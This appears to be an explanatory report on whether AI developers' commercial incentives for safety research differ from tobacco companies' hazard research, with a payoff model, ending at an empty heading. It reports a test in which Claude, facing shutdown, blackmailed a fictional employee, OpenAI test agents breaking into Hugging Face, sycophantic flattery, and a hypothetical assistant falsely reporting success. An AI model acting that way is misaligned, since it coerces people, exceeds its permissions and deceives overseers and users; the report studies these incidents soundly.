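# Safety research that makes AI products more valuable, compared with tobacco hazard research

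## What the comparison with tobacco is about

Cigarette makers and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have both paid for research into the harm their products do, but the commercial value of that research differs. A cigarette company that proved its product caused cancer could not use the proof to sell anything. A company that finds its AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, ignoring instructions can retrain it to follow them and sell the improved version.

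People disagree about whether the commercial value of safety research gives AI developers better reasons than cigarette makers had to look for dangers and tell the public about them. The dispute mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, takes the hopeful view. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, quotes him telling Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability". Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in late 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. But Amodei is describing his own product, and "trust" applies to some safety research much more than to the rest.

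### The terms

A kitchen knife will do as an example for most of the vocabulary.

*Hazard research* finds out whether and how a product does harm. A knife maker does hazard research when it watches people chop onions and records when their hands slip. In AI, it usually means testing what a model (the trained system underneath an assistant) will do. In one Anthropic test, described by CBS News, staff gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company called SummitBridge. The emails showed that the company was about to shut Claude down, and that Kyle, the only employee who could prevent it, was having an affair. Claude threatened to forward the evidence to the board unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown within five minutes. The testers had built the scenario to leave the model few options, so the result shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary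 use.

*Mitigation* is a change to a product, or to the way people use it, that reduces a known or suspected hazard. For example, a raised ridge on a knife can stop the hand from sliding onto the blade. Anthropic says that it made changes after the blackmail test and that Claude, when retested, no longer attempted blackmail. Treating an injury afterwards is not mitigation. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) quotes a 2024 article by Irene van den Berg and coauthors on tobacco companies that have invested in medicine: Philip Morris International took over Vectura, whose inhaler is used by patients with chronic lung disease, and Japan Tobacco's drug business makes treatments for lung cancer. These investments gave the companies medical products to sell but did not change the cigarette.

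An *inherent hazard* is one that a company cannot remove without removing what customers buy the product for. A knife's sharp edge is a clear example. Cigarettes seem to be a less clear one, since companies developed less harmful designs and then abandoned them. AI also has inherent hazards. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests each new version of Claude, told CBS News that the capabilities a model would need to help make a biological weapon are usually the ones it would use to help make vaccines. A developer can mitigate the hazard by training the model to refuse certain requests, but the ability is part of what a pharmaceutical company pays for.

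*Alignment* means getting an AI system to do what its developer and its users intend. If a traveller asks for the cheapest refundable ticket, an aligned assistant books it, while a badly aligned one books a cheaper non-refundable ticket and reports success. Alignment does not remove every hazard. An assistant that does exactly what users ask is dangerous when a user asks for a weapon, which the developer does not intend it to provide.

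The *overlap of safety and usefulness* is how much research makes a product both less harmful and more worth paying for. A non-slip knife handle prevents cuts and makes chopping easier, so research on handles has a large overlap. A blade lock that the cook must release before every use also prevents cuts, but most cooks would pay to be rid of it. Teaching an AI assistant to book the right ticket is like the handle. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous chemicals is more like the lock, at least for a chemistry student whose innocent question it blocks.

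The overlap varies from one piece of research to the next, so general statements about whether safety pays tend to go wrong. Amodei has made one in each direction, and both can be true of Anthropic at the same time. In addition to his remark about trust, he said on a podcast in February 2026, according to Rogelberg, that Anthropic works under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and makes things harder for itself with its safety work.

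### Comparing like with like

People who contrast cigarettes with AI usually use two examples that do not match. The AI example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers studied RLHF partly for safety before it helped make assistants good enough to sell. The tobacco example is the companies' secret studies of what smoking does to the body.

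Comparing RLHF with the tobacco companies' secret studies makes the AI industry's position look more different from the cigarette makers' than it is. RLHF is a mitigation that changes the product, while the secret studies were hazard research, which gave the companies information about the product without changing it. It is hardly surprising that the mitigation helped sales more. The closer counterpart to the secret studies is the testing of models for dangerous behaviour.

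| | Cigarettes | AI assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard research | Company studies of what smoking does to the body | Tests of whether a model will blackmail someone or help to make a weapon |
| Mitigation | Less harmful cigarette designs, which companies abandoned | RLHF and other retraining, refusals, filters |

The two industries are fairly similar within the first row. Nobody pays to learn that Claude threatened Kyle, just as smokers would not have paid to learn about tumours. But the AI company may be able to fix the problem in a way that customers will reward, and its finding has commercial value only to the extent that such a fix is likely. If the hazard is inherent, or if the fix annoys paying customers, the finding does no more to help sell the product than tobacco hazard research did.

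### Three decisions

A company that suspects a hazard has to decide whether to fund research on it, whether to publish the findings, and whether to publish how to fix it. It can say yes to one and no to another, as tobacco companies did.

In the early 1950s, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024), Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which claimed in 1986 to have spent more than $130 million on independent research that had produced nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports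 that most of the money paid for work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. They looked for projects that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets.

So the total a company spends on research, even on health or safety research, is weak evidence of whether it is looking for hazards. The same caution applies to AI. CBS News counted about 60 research teams inside Anthropic, but some of those teams identify threats, some build safeguards and some study the economy, and only identifying threats is plainly hazard research.

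Published papers are also a poor guide because a count of them misses any study that was never published. Braun and colleagues found 8,077 articles, up to January 2022, with at least one author from the tobacco industry. Chemistry had the largest share, and public health and oncology had barely 1% each. This may mean the industry avoided hazard research, although toxicology, which can be hazard research, was among the main fields.

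The comparison also concerns whether companies publish what they find. In 1954 the cigarette companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, claiming to put people's health above every other business consideration. Abdalla and Abdalla write that the companies internally acknowledged the conclusions of the studies linking smoking to cancer. Braun and colleagues note that as late as 1999 the companies held that the hazards of smoking were unproven, while some of their own scientists privately disagreed.

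Anthropic handled the blackmail result very differently. The company published it in a May 2025 safety report, where it also admitted that the model had complied with dangerous requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. It said it had since fixed that fault. This is evidence that an AI developer will sometimes publish an unflattering finding about its own product, but outsiders cannot tell from the published findings how many it withholds.

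Publishing a hazard also does not always hurt the publisher. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack in which AI did most of the work. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, replied that the warning was a way to frighten legislators into regulating open-source models (ones that anyone can download and run) out of existence. LeCun had an interest of his own, and the attack may have been just as Anthropic described it. Still, a cigarette maker had no comparable way to profit from announcing that cigarettes kill. On the other hand, an AI developer can have an honest reason for silence, since a detailed account of how to get weapon instructions out of a model would help people who want to build weapons, whereas learning that smoking causes cancer does not make anyone more dangerous.

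The question of publishing a method rarely arises until someone has a repair. In the blackmail case, publishing the method matters a good deal because Anthropic found the same behaviour in almost all the popular models it tested from other companies. Those companies could learn from the finding that they had a problem, but to fix it they needed to find a method or be given one. In its account, CBS News mentions only that Anthropic "made changes". Here a large overlap between safety and commercial value may work against the public. If a repair makes the assistant better to use, the developer has a commercial reason both to pay for the research and to keep the method from its rivals.

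### Who has compared AI with tobacco, and why

Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison of AI with tobacco is about industry money in universities. Like much of the talk of AI as the new tobacco, it has little to do with selling safer products. They took four purposes for such money from the tobacco literature: to make the company look socially responsible, to influence what funded universities do, to steer the questions that individual scientists ask, and to find academics who could be useful later. They then looked for the same effects among large technology companies, in which they included Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

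Their best-known numbers come from the computer science departments at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI and whose funding they could trace, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money directly from one of these companies. They could not trace the funding of another 16. That is a high share, but it was also 58% among all professors working on AI (48 of 83). This suggests that the companies fund AI research generally, and gives no sign that they single out their critics. The figures also do not show that the money changed anybody's conclusions.

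The two authors acknowledge weak points in the analogy. Technology companies are commonly seen as having done more good than harm, and the damage from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from lung cancer. The authors do not claim that the companies intend to distort research, because they cannot prove it. Litigation exposed the cigarette makers' intentions, but when the two authors wrote, no lawsuit had forced technology companies to release comparable files. They did have some leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. They also say they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because they wanted to jolt academics who had seen early versions of the paper and could not understand how funding might sway their research.

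Amodei uses the comparison to make a point about disclosure. In an interview with Anderson Cooper for 60 Minutes' *The President's Pardon, Anthropic, Chess Boxing*, which CBS broadcast on 16 November 2025, he warned that AI companies that do not speak openly about risks could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and kept quiet about them. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he went further in September 2026, accusing the industry of having "lied" about the risks of AI for too long. Amodei heads a company that sells itself on openness, so the warning is also an advertisement, and critics have called Anthropic's approach "safety theater". He answered that charge in the 2025 interview by saying that some of his claims can be checked now and others will depend on the future.

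Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, compares AI companies with tobacco companies on their marketing. She argues that AI companies lie to the public to sell products, as many companies have before, and that there is good reason to think they do so knowingly. She also cites Abdalla and Abdalla on the funding of academics. Her argument relies largely on precedents from the tobacco and petrochemical industries, which are fair grounds for suspicion. But showing that a particular AI company knowingly misled people would require showing what it knew, and that takes the company's own hazard research.

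Lawyers may get to see some of it, as they did when litigation brought the cigarette makers' files into the open. An AI developer that records an unwelcome test result today has to consider that a prosecutor may read it later. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) recalls that almost every American state sued the tobacco industry in the 1990s, and that the settlements cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. Stan takes the phrase "Big Tobacco moment" from Senator Ed Markey, who used it about social media. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe and that it played a part in mass shootings and in the suicides of some users.

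## Four views of what commercially useful safety research does to developers

Fear of a lawsuit like Florida's gives a developer a reason not to look for hazards, or at least not to write down what it finds, while the expectation of selling a better assistant once a hazard is fixed gives it a reason to look. People who follow the industry disagree about which reason is usually stronger, and most of their arguments fit one of four views. The views overlap, and someone could reasonably hold one about office assistants and another about chatbots for lonely teenagers.

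### The shared-interest view

On the shared-interest view, the history of the cigarette makers is a poor guide to what AI developers will do, because developers have commercial reasons to find, fix and report hazards. Some of its most confident proponents run AI companies. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Anthropic started with no idea of how to make money, and then found what Dario Amodei calls "synergies" between its safety work and the models that businesses wanted. Kate Jensen, who used to run the company's sales, put what customers care about as a question: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

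If an AI assistant on a bank's website invents a refund policy or reveals somebody's balance, the bank pays for the mistake and may change supplier, so the developer wants to find the fault before the bank does. Economists make this argument about products in general, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply it to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Customers who can tell how safe products are will avoid unsafe ones or pay less for them. The maker of an unsafe product also risks a damaged reputation, lawsuits and new regulation.

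Developers compete for staff as well as customers. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety, and they founded Anthropic, which became a serious rival. By the summer of 2025, according to Kahn, Anthropic was reporting $3.1 billion in revenue from companies that build its models into their own software, compared with OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

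A disaster at one developer could also hurt the others. Askell and colleagues list shared losses of this kind among the conditions that help companies cooperate on safety. The losses are shared because customers find it hard to compare assistants on rare failures. If ChatGPT cannot fill in a tax form, Anthropic can win the customer by showing that Claude can. But if ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic cannot easily show that Claude never would, and the customer may give up on assistants altogether. Developers therefore have a reason to share safety methods even while they guard the methods that make their models more capable. They also have a reason to keep a useful repair secret, and which reason is stronger probably depends on whether customers can see the difference the repair makes.

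Some sales evidence supports the view, but it is narrow. Anthropic told Kahn that it had more than 300,000 business customers, and a manager at the software company Salesforce said that clients in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. But Kahn also writes that Claude was winning business largely because it did better than its rivals at the work companies needed, above all writing software. That is evidence that customers pay for reliability, where safety and usefulness overlap a lot, but it is weak evidence on whether they would pay for safety research on, for example, biological weapons.

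Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has defended the view by saying that "no one says 'we want a less safe product'", according to Briefly's news digest *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. That is surely true, but customers also ask for cheaper products. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, told Kahn that a coding tool IBM had built with several AI models would probably have been too expensive if it had used only Claude.

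The investor-minded blogger mhdempsey argues in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* that "safety lost the market", meaning that the AI safety movement wrongly bet that users, regulators and investors would reward a focus on safety. Anthropic's growth makes this claim look too sweeping, but in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Like the blade lock on the kitchen knife, a promise to pause doesn't obviously make the product more useful, and competition seems to have led Anthropic to weaken it.

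Talking about safety may also lose developers more business than it wins. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, writes that airlines learned to keep danger out of their advertising, and by the 1930s had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. According to an aviation security expert, the industry then permanently stopped using the word "safe". Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating Pan Am's mistake. One of Anthropic's television advertisements showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had thought it was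 satire.

She connects this to polls showing that the public has turned against AI, including a Gallup survey in which nearly half of Americans under 30 said it does more harm than good. The polls cannot establish that the warnings caused this shift, which Amodei attributes to the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it promised. The airlines stopped advertising safety but kept working on it. If Gioino is right, a developer could likewise have good commercial reasons to do hazard research and equally good ones to keep quiet about the results.

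### The selection view

People who hold the selection view accept that companies fund some safety research for commercial reasons, but think they fund only research on hazards that customers will pay to have fixed. A bank will pay for an assistant that does not leak account numbers, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that cannot help a stranger make a virus.

Most of the economic argument comes from Askell and colleagues, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation. They argue that customers often cannot judge how safe a complex AI system is, just as passengers cannot judge an aeroplane's software, so they cannot pay more for the safer one. Some harm also falls on people who never bought the product, as with the possible brake fault that led to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens and put pedestrians in danger as well as drivers. A company that does not have to pay for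 harm to outsiders will tend to spend too little on preventing it. If the first company to sell a new kind of system gains a lasting advantage, companies also have a reason to shorten testing. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, which would weaken the pressure to hurry. They conclude that AI companies have the same kinds of incentives to be careful as companies in other industries, but that these appear to be weaker.

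This argument also affects which safety research charities and governments should fund. A company that cares only about profit will spend money on safety until another dollar spent there earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. Suppose it reaches that point after spending $10 million on research into following instructions. If a charity then gives $4 million for the same work, the company can cut its own spending to $6 million and use the other $4 million to make its models more capable. The charity has paid for almost no extra safety. It would do better to fund research the company would never have funded, such as work on hazards that only much more capable systems would pose, or on how governments could verify a treaty limiting AI.

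This argument holds if the charity and the company would buy identical work, as the example assumes, but they often would not. An outside researcher can publish an unwelcome result about any developer, and people who care about a hazard may investigate it more thoroughly than people who have to satisfy a manager's measure of progress.

Whether companies will pay for a given line of research is also hard to predict. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Kahn lists it among the questions that businesses care about, though companies might be expected to neglect it because customers buy the answers and not the explanation. Research on models that hide their aims from the people in charge of them may likewise become very important to a company once it lets an assistant make payments. RLHF itself became commercially valuable when it became part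 of the product.

Accidents can also change which safety research is commercially useful. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. A developer has much stronger commercial reasons to prevent a failure that its customers have just read about. On balance, this supports the selection view, because it means that spending follows hazards that have already caused public embarrassment, so a hazard that gives no early warning would get little money until it was too late.

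### The tobacco-parallel view

The tobacco-parallel view is a more serious charge against the industry than neglect. On this view, AI developers face the same incentives as cigarette makers, and they influence the evidence about their products, ask for more research before anyone makes a rule, and profit from some of the features that do harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case companies promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, then said the evidence was too uncertain to act on. To show how familiar this argument is, the paper quotes several calls for better evidence without naming their sources and asks readers to guess who made them. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress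 about smoking in 1965, and another is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California bill on AI safety.

The resemblance is striking but proves less than it seems to, because people who ask for evidence are sometimes right that there isn't any. The stronger argument is about who holds the evidence. AI companies know the most about their own models and choose what to release. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. If governments wait to make rules until they have proof that the companies hold, they could wait a very long time. Casper and colleagues conclude that the earliest rules should require companies to disclose evidence. This makes sense even if no company is acting in bad faith.

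They also found that 5 of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to companies that the article did not list. They add that people who want evidence first are a varied group and should not all come under suspicion. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes a similar case and ends by quoting S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while it was hiding what it knew. Green later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, but Green was in a position to know how his company had used that demand.

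Amodei may be the best source for the claim about harmful features. He told Kahn that companies selling to consumers tend to end up making money from advertising, which gives them an incentive to make their products addictive. He thinks this leads to low-quality generated videos and chatbots that act as girlfriends. He was contrasting such companies with Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, so the remark is partly a criticism of competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If people return to a chatbot because it flatters them, the developer's marketing department may like the flattery. A developer that removes it can expect to lose visits, much as a cigarette maker could expect to lose smokers by removing the nicotine.

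### AlgorithmWatch's version, and the replies to it

The tobacco parallel fits badly in one respect, because cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies say that theirs might kill everyone. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, thinks that the warnings serve the same purpose as the denials. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he argues that cigarette companies protected themselves by asking for more research, and that AI companies found a better strategy, which was to talk about harms that have not happened yet so that politicians would pay less attention to those that have.

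Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Government documents about the risks of AI, including an American one from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021, did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a halt to the development of new language models, but none of them halted. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warnings of extinction and a few seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves. Some months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken the AI Act. He adds that Musk had used the same trick before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a passenger capsule system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway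 in California.

Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. Another explanation for the timing is that the releases of ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 made powerful AI look much closer, so many people who had never worried about it began to.

Mulgan (2026) makes the accusation more broadly in *The AI distraction machine*, which sets out seven moves by which technology companies avoid being governed. Talk of extinction is only one of them. Another is paying for work on the safety of models, which he says companies nearly always offer as an alternative to legislation. On this account, safety research is part of the distraction, rather like the studies of keeping birds as pets that the Council for Tobacco Research paid for. Mulgan also says that technology leaders call for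 regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, a claim that could be at least partly checked against lobbying records.

Some critics think the warnings serve mainly as advertising. According to Marx (2026) in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, stories about rogue AI get press coverage and impress investors. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction also serve to boast about how powerful the technology is. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant frightening the public into supporting rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals.

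These accusations conflict somewhat. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies are dodging regulation, while Sacks thinks one of them is seeking it. Both could be partly right if a company welcomed rules about distant catastrophes and resisted rules about present harm. Anthropic did endorse, against the wishes of the White House, a California law that requires developers to disclose what they are doing to avert catastrophe.

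*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the fullest reply. It answers all three accusations, though it does not mention AlgorithmWatch. Alexander starts with people who have no product to sell. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. (In an earlier survey of the same kind, by one reading, about a third of 800 researchers gave 10% or more.) He also lists people who lost money by speaking up. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company, says he is not worried.

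Alexander then shows that some executives held these beliefs long before they could profit from them. Amodei took part in a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety.

This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says. It is much weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril, whose argument could hold even if every executive were sincere. A company may repeat an honest belief more often because it is convenient. Kayser-Bril's argument depends on talk of extinction drawing attention away from present harm, and somebody has tested whether it does.

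*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how different descriptions of AI's risks affect people's concerns. According to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, and they stayed worried about present problems after reading dramatic warnings. This is evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about the public, but Kayser-Bril's claim is mainly about politicians, who have limited time for legislation and hear from lobbyists every week. We can't learn from an online experiment how von der Leyen's staff spent the summer of 2023. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

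The economist Noah Smith thinks the warnings are terrible advertising. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he imagines a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses the family and has a 2 to 25% chance of wiping out humanity. The range comes from Altman, who once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and Amodei, who has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Gioino offers a way to reconcile Smith with Serazio. She thinks Anthropic's warnings reassured engineers, investors and corporate buyers, who took them as a sign of diligence, but alarmed everybody else. A warning could therefore help a company raise money and still damage the industry's standing with voters.

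If Kayser-Bril is even partly right, openness about distant dangers is weak evidence that a developer will be open about present ones. A warning about extinction does a developer little commercial harm when no customer expects the version on sale to cause it. Disclosing faults in a product that people already pay for is stronger evidence of openness. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report disclosed one such fault, although the company said it had already fixed it.

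### The acceleration view

Everyone described so far would welcome more good safety research from an AI company. People who hold the acceleration view are not sure they should, because they think useful safety research can increase danger by speeding up the development and sale of more capable systems.

Suppose a company will sell a household robot only if its chance of seriously injuring someone in a year is below 1 in 1,000. Its robot's chance is 1 in 100, so the robot stays in the laboratory and injures no customers. Safety researchers then bring the chance down to 1 in 2,000, and the company sells a million robots. Each robot is twenty times safer than before, but together they seriously injure about 500 people a year. A million households also have less housework to do, which may be worth the injuries. The trade gets worse if the researchers fixed only the faults that show up in a laboratory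 and left one that appears when the robots become cleverer.

The argument continues that reliable products bring in revenue, which pays for more capable models, and that success attracts competitors who do the same. Anthropic's managers describe something like this with approval. Kahn reports that the company expected its revenue to reach a rate of close to $10 billion a year by the end of 2025, more than ten times its 2024 revenue, and was still spending more than it earned. Mike Krieger, its chief product officer, said that it develops specialised products only if they help to solve a problem in general intelligence or create "a flywheel effect" that speeds progress towards superhuman AI. He put Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in the second category. If safety research helped to sell Claude Code, as Anthropic's account of the product's success implies, then by Krieger's reasoning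 it also helped to speed progress towards superhuman AI.

Remmelt concludes in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that people worried about AI should not take even safety jobs at the leading companies, and criticises 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, for listing them. 80,000 Hours disagreed, saying that for some of its readers working at one of these companies could be the best step available, even in a role unrelated to safety. The usual reasons for taking such a job include being able to see what a company is doing, influence colleagues informally, and blow the whistle if it becomes reckless. These benefits depend on somebody actually blowing the whistle, which nobody can promise in advance.

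A harder problem for the acceleration view is what would have happened without the research. If a competitor would have sold a million robots with the 1 in 100 fault, those robots would have injured 10,000 people a year, and the research prevented 9,500 of those injuries. The selection view raises a similar problem, because if companies would have paid for the useful research anyway, an outsider who does it first has not made the world much safer or sped things up much. So the acceleration view is most convincing about useful research that companies would not have done for some years and that came from people who wanted to reduce danger. RLHF is the case people argue about. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, and Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, have publicly disagreed about how much it sped things up.

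Some people go further and worry that by preventing small accidents, which frighten governments into acting, safety research might leave everyone less prepared for a large one. This worry has some merit, since the Hugging Face break-in did more to change minds than many reports had. But relying on small accidents as warnings is uncomfortable, because the people hurt in them have not agreed to serve that purpose and nobody knows whether the next accident will be small.

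### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

1. Why did safer cigarettes fail? If smokers simply didn't want them, the story supports the selection view, because companies dropped a repair that customers would not reward. If companies dropped them for fear of what a safer cigarette would admit about the ordinary kind, AI developers could have the same fear, and the tobacco parallel is closer than it looks.

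2. How much did RLHF matter commercially? The shared-interest and acceleration views both need it to have mattered a lot, and then disagree about whether that was good news. If developers could have sold assistants about as well with some other method, both lose their best example.

3. Which AI hazards please customers? Flattery is the obvious candidate. If there are only a few such hazards, commerce will work against most of the others. If there are many, a developer will often find that a repair costs it sales, as the tobacco-parallel view predicts.

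4. What do developers fund? On the selection view, money should pile up on reliability and run thin on hazards that customers never meet. The shared-interest view predicts a wider spread, since a disaster of any kind would hurt the whole industry.

5. What do developers publish? Someone who holds the shared-interest view should expect to see unflattering findings about products on sale, and shared repairs. Kayser-Bril would expect plenty about distant catastrophe and much less about harm that is happening now.

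## A worked model of what a company gains or loses by finding a hazard

What a company could gain by learning about a hazard depends partly on whether customers want the safer product, such as whether smokers would have bought safer cigarettes or whether users would miss a chatbot's flattery. A small payoff model can illustrate this, using numbers invented for this report. The numbers can be read as millions of dollars, but the important results are which choice comes out best and how much the numbers would have to change before another choice did.

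### The choices

Suppose a company that cares only about money suspects that its product does harm. It can decide never to look. If it looks and the hazard is real, it can bury the finding, warn people without fixing the product, fix the product silently, fix it and publish the finding, or fix it and publish both the finding and the method of repair. The value of each choice depends on nine quantities. Eight of them vary, and the ninth, q, is the chance that the company's internal files become public through a lawsuit or a leak, which is fixed at 0.25.

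| | Meaning | Cigarette | Assistant that ignores instructions | Flattery that users like | Hazard that falls on outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | Loss the company expects from a real hazard if it never looks | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| A | Extra liability for knowing and not acting | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| f | Share of the hazard that a fix removes | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Change in the product's value from the fix | 0 | 50 | −30 | 0 |
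| K | Cost of the fix | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| R | Goodwill from disclosure | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| D | Losses from disclosure | 100 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| S | Advantage lost by publishing the method | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A company that buries a finding still expects to lose H, because the product is as harmful as before. It also risks A, the extra damages a jury might award against a company that knew, but only if the files become public, so it counts A at a quarter of its value. A fix removes a share f of both losses. The next table gives the payoffs if the hazard is real.

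| Choice | Payoff | Cigarette | Assistant | Flattery | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never look | −H | −10 | −5 | −10 | −1 |
| Bury | −H − qA | −20 | −6 | −20 | −2 |
| Warn without fixing | −H − A + R − D | −150 | −7 | −67 | 0 |
| Fix silently | B − K − (1−f)(H + qA) | −21 | 45 | −35 | −10 |
| Fix and publish the finding | B − K − (1−f)(H + A) + R − D | −145 | 47 | −52 | −5 |
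| Publish the method too | the same, minus S | −145 | 37 | −52 | −5 |
| Best informed choice minus never looking | | −10 | 52 | −10 | 1 |

Looking for a hazard is profitable when the chance that the hazard is real, multiplied by the gain in the last row, exceeds the cost of the research. With a 10% chance that the assistant ignores instructions, the company would spend up to 5.2 to find out. In the cigarette case the gain is negative, so the company would not do the research even if it were free.

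### The four cases

In the cigarette case the fix removes only a fifth of the harm, and smokers will pay nothing extra for it. Announcing anything costs 100, because everyone who smoked the old kind can use the announcement as evidence. This is the admission problem. A company that already knows of the hazard does best to bury the finding, which comes to −20, compared with −21 for a silent fix. A silent fix is better than burying when B + f(H + qA) is greater than K, and here the sum is 4 and K is 5. If the chance of the files coming out rose above 37.5%, the company would do better to fix the cigarette silently. Not having looked would be better still, because it costs 10 whatever the chance of a leak.

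The assistant that ignores instructions represents the sort of hazard that developers reduced by training on human feedback. The company fixes it, publishes the finding and keeps the method. Most of the reward comes from B. Without B, the company would still fix the fault, but the gain from looking would fall from 52 to 2, and at a 10% chance of a real hazard the research would be worth only 0.2. The company prefers to keep its method because sharing it costs 10. If a rule forced it to share, it would still end up with 37, so the rule would not stop the research, at least until rivals had copied enough repairs to shrink the next B.

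Flattery has a complete and cheap fix, but the company doesn't use it because users value the product 30 less without flattery. Askell and colleagues give a more respectable example of a fix that makes a product worse to use, a limit on the speed of a self-driving car. The company's choices rank in the same order as for the cigarette, with never looking first, then burying the finding, then fixing the hazard silently, and both kinds of publicity far behind. One important difference is that nobody had a complete fix for the cigarette, whereas a government that wanted flattery removed could require the fix.

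Where the harm falls on outsiders, such as the victims of a stranger who gets help with a virus, customers do not care and lawsuits are unlikely to reach the company. The company scores 0 if it warns about the hazard without fixing it, and −1 if it never looks. Warning earns it goodwill, and not fixing the hazard saves it the 10 that a fix would cost. This result is fragile, because the company would not look if the goodwill from disclosure fell from 10 to 8. The result also bears on Kayser-Bril's complaint about warnings of distant catastrophe, since a company could publish many such warnings, all of them true, and fix very little.

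### Why customers do not simply assume the worst

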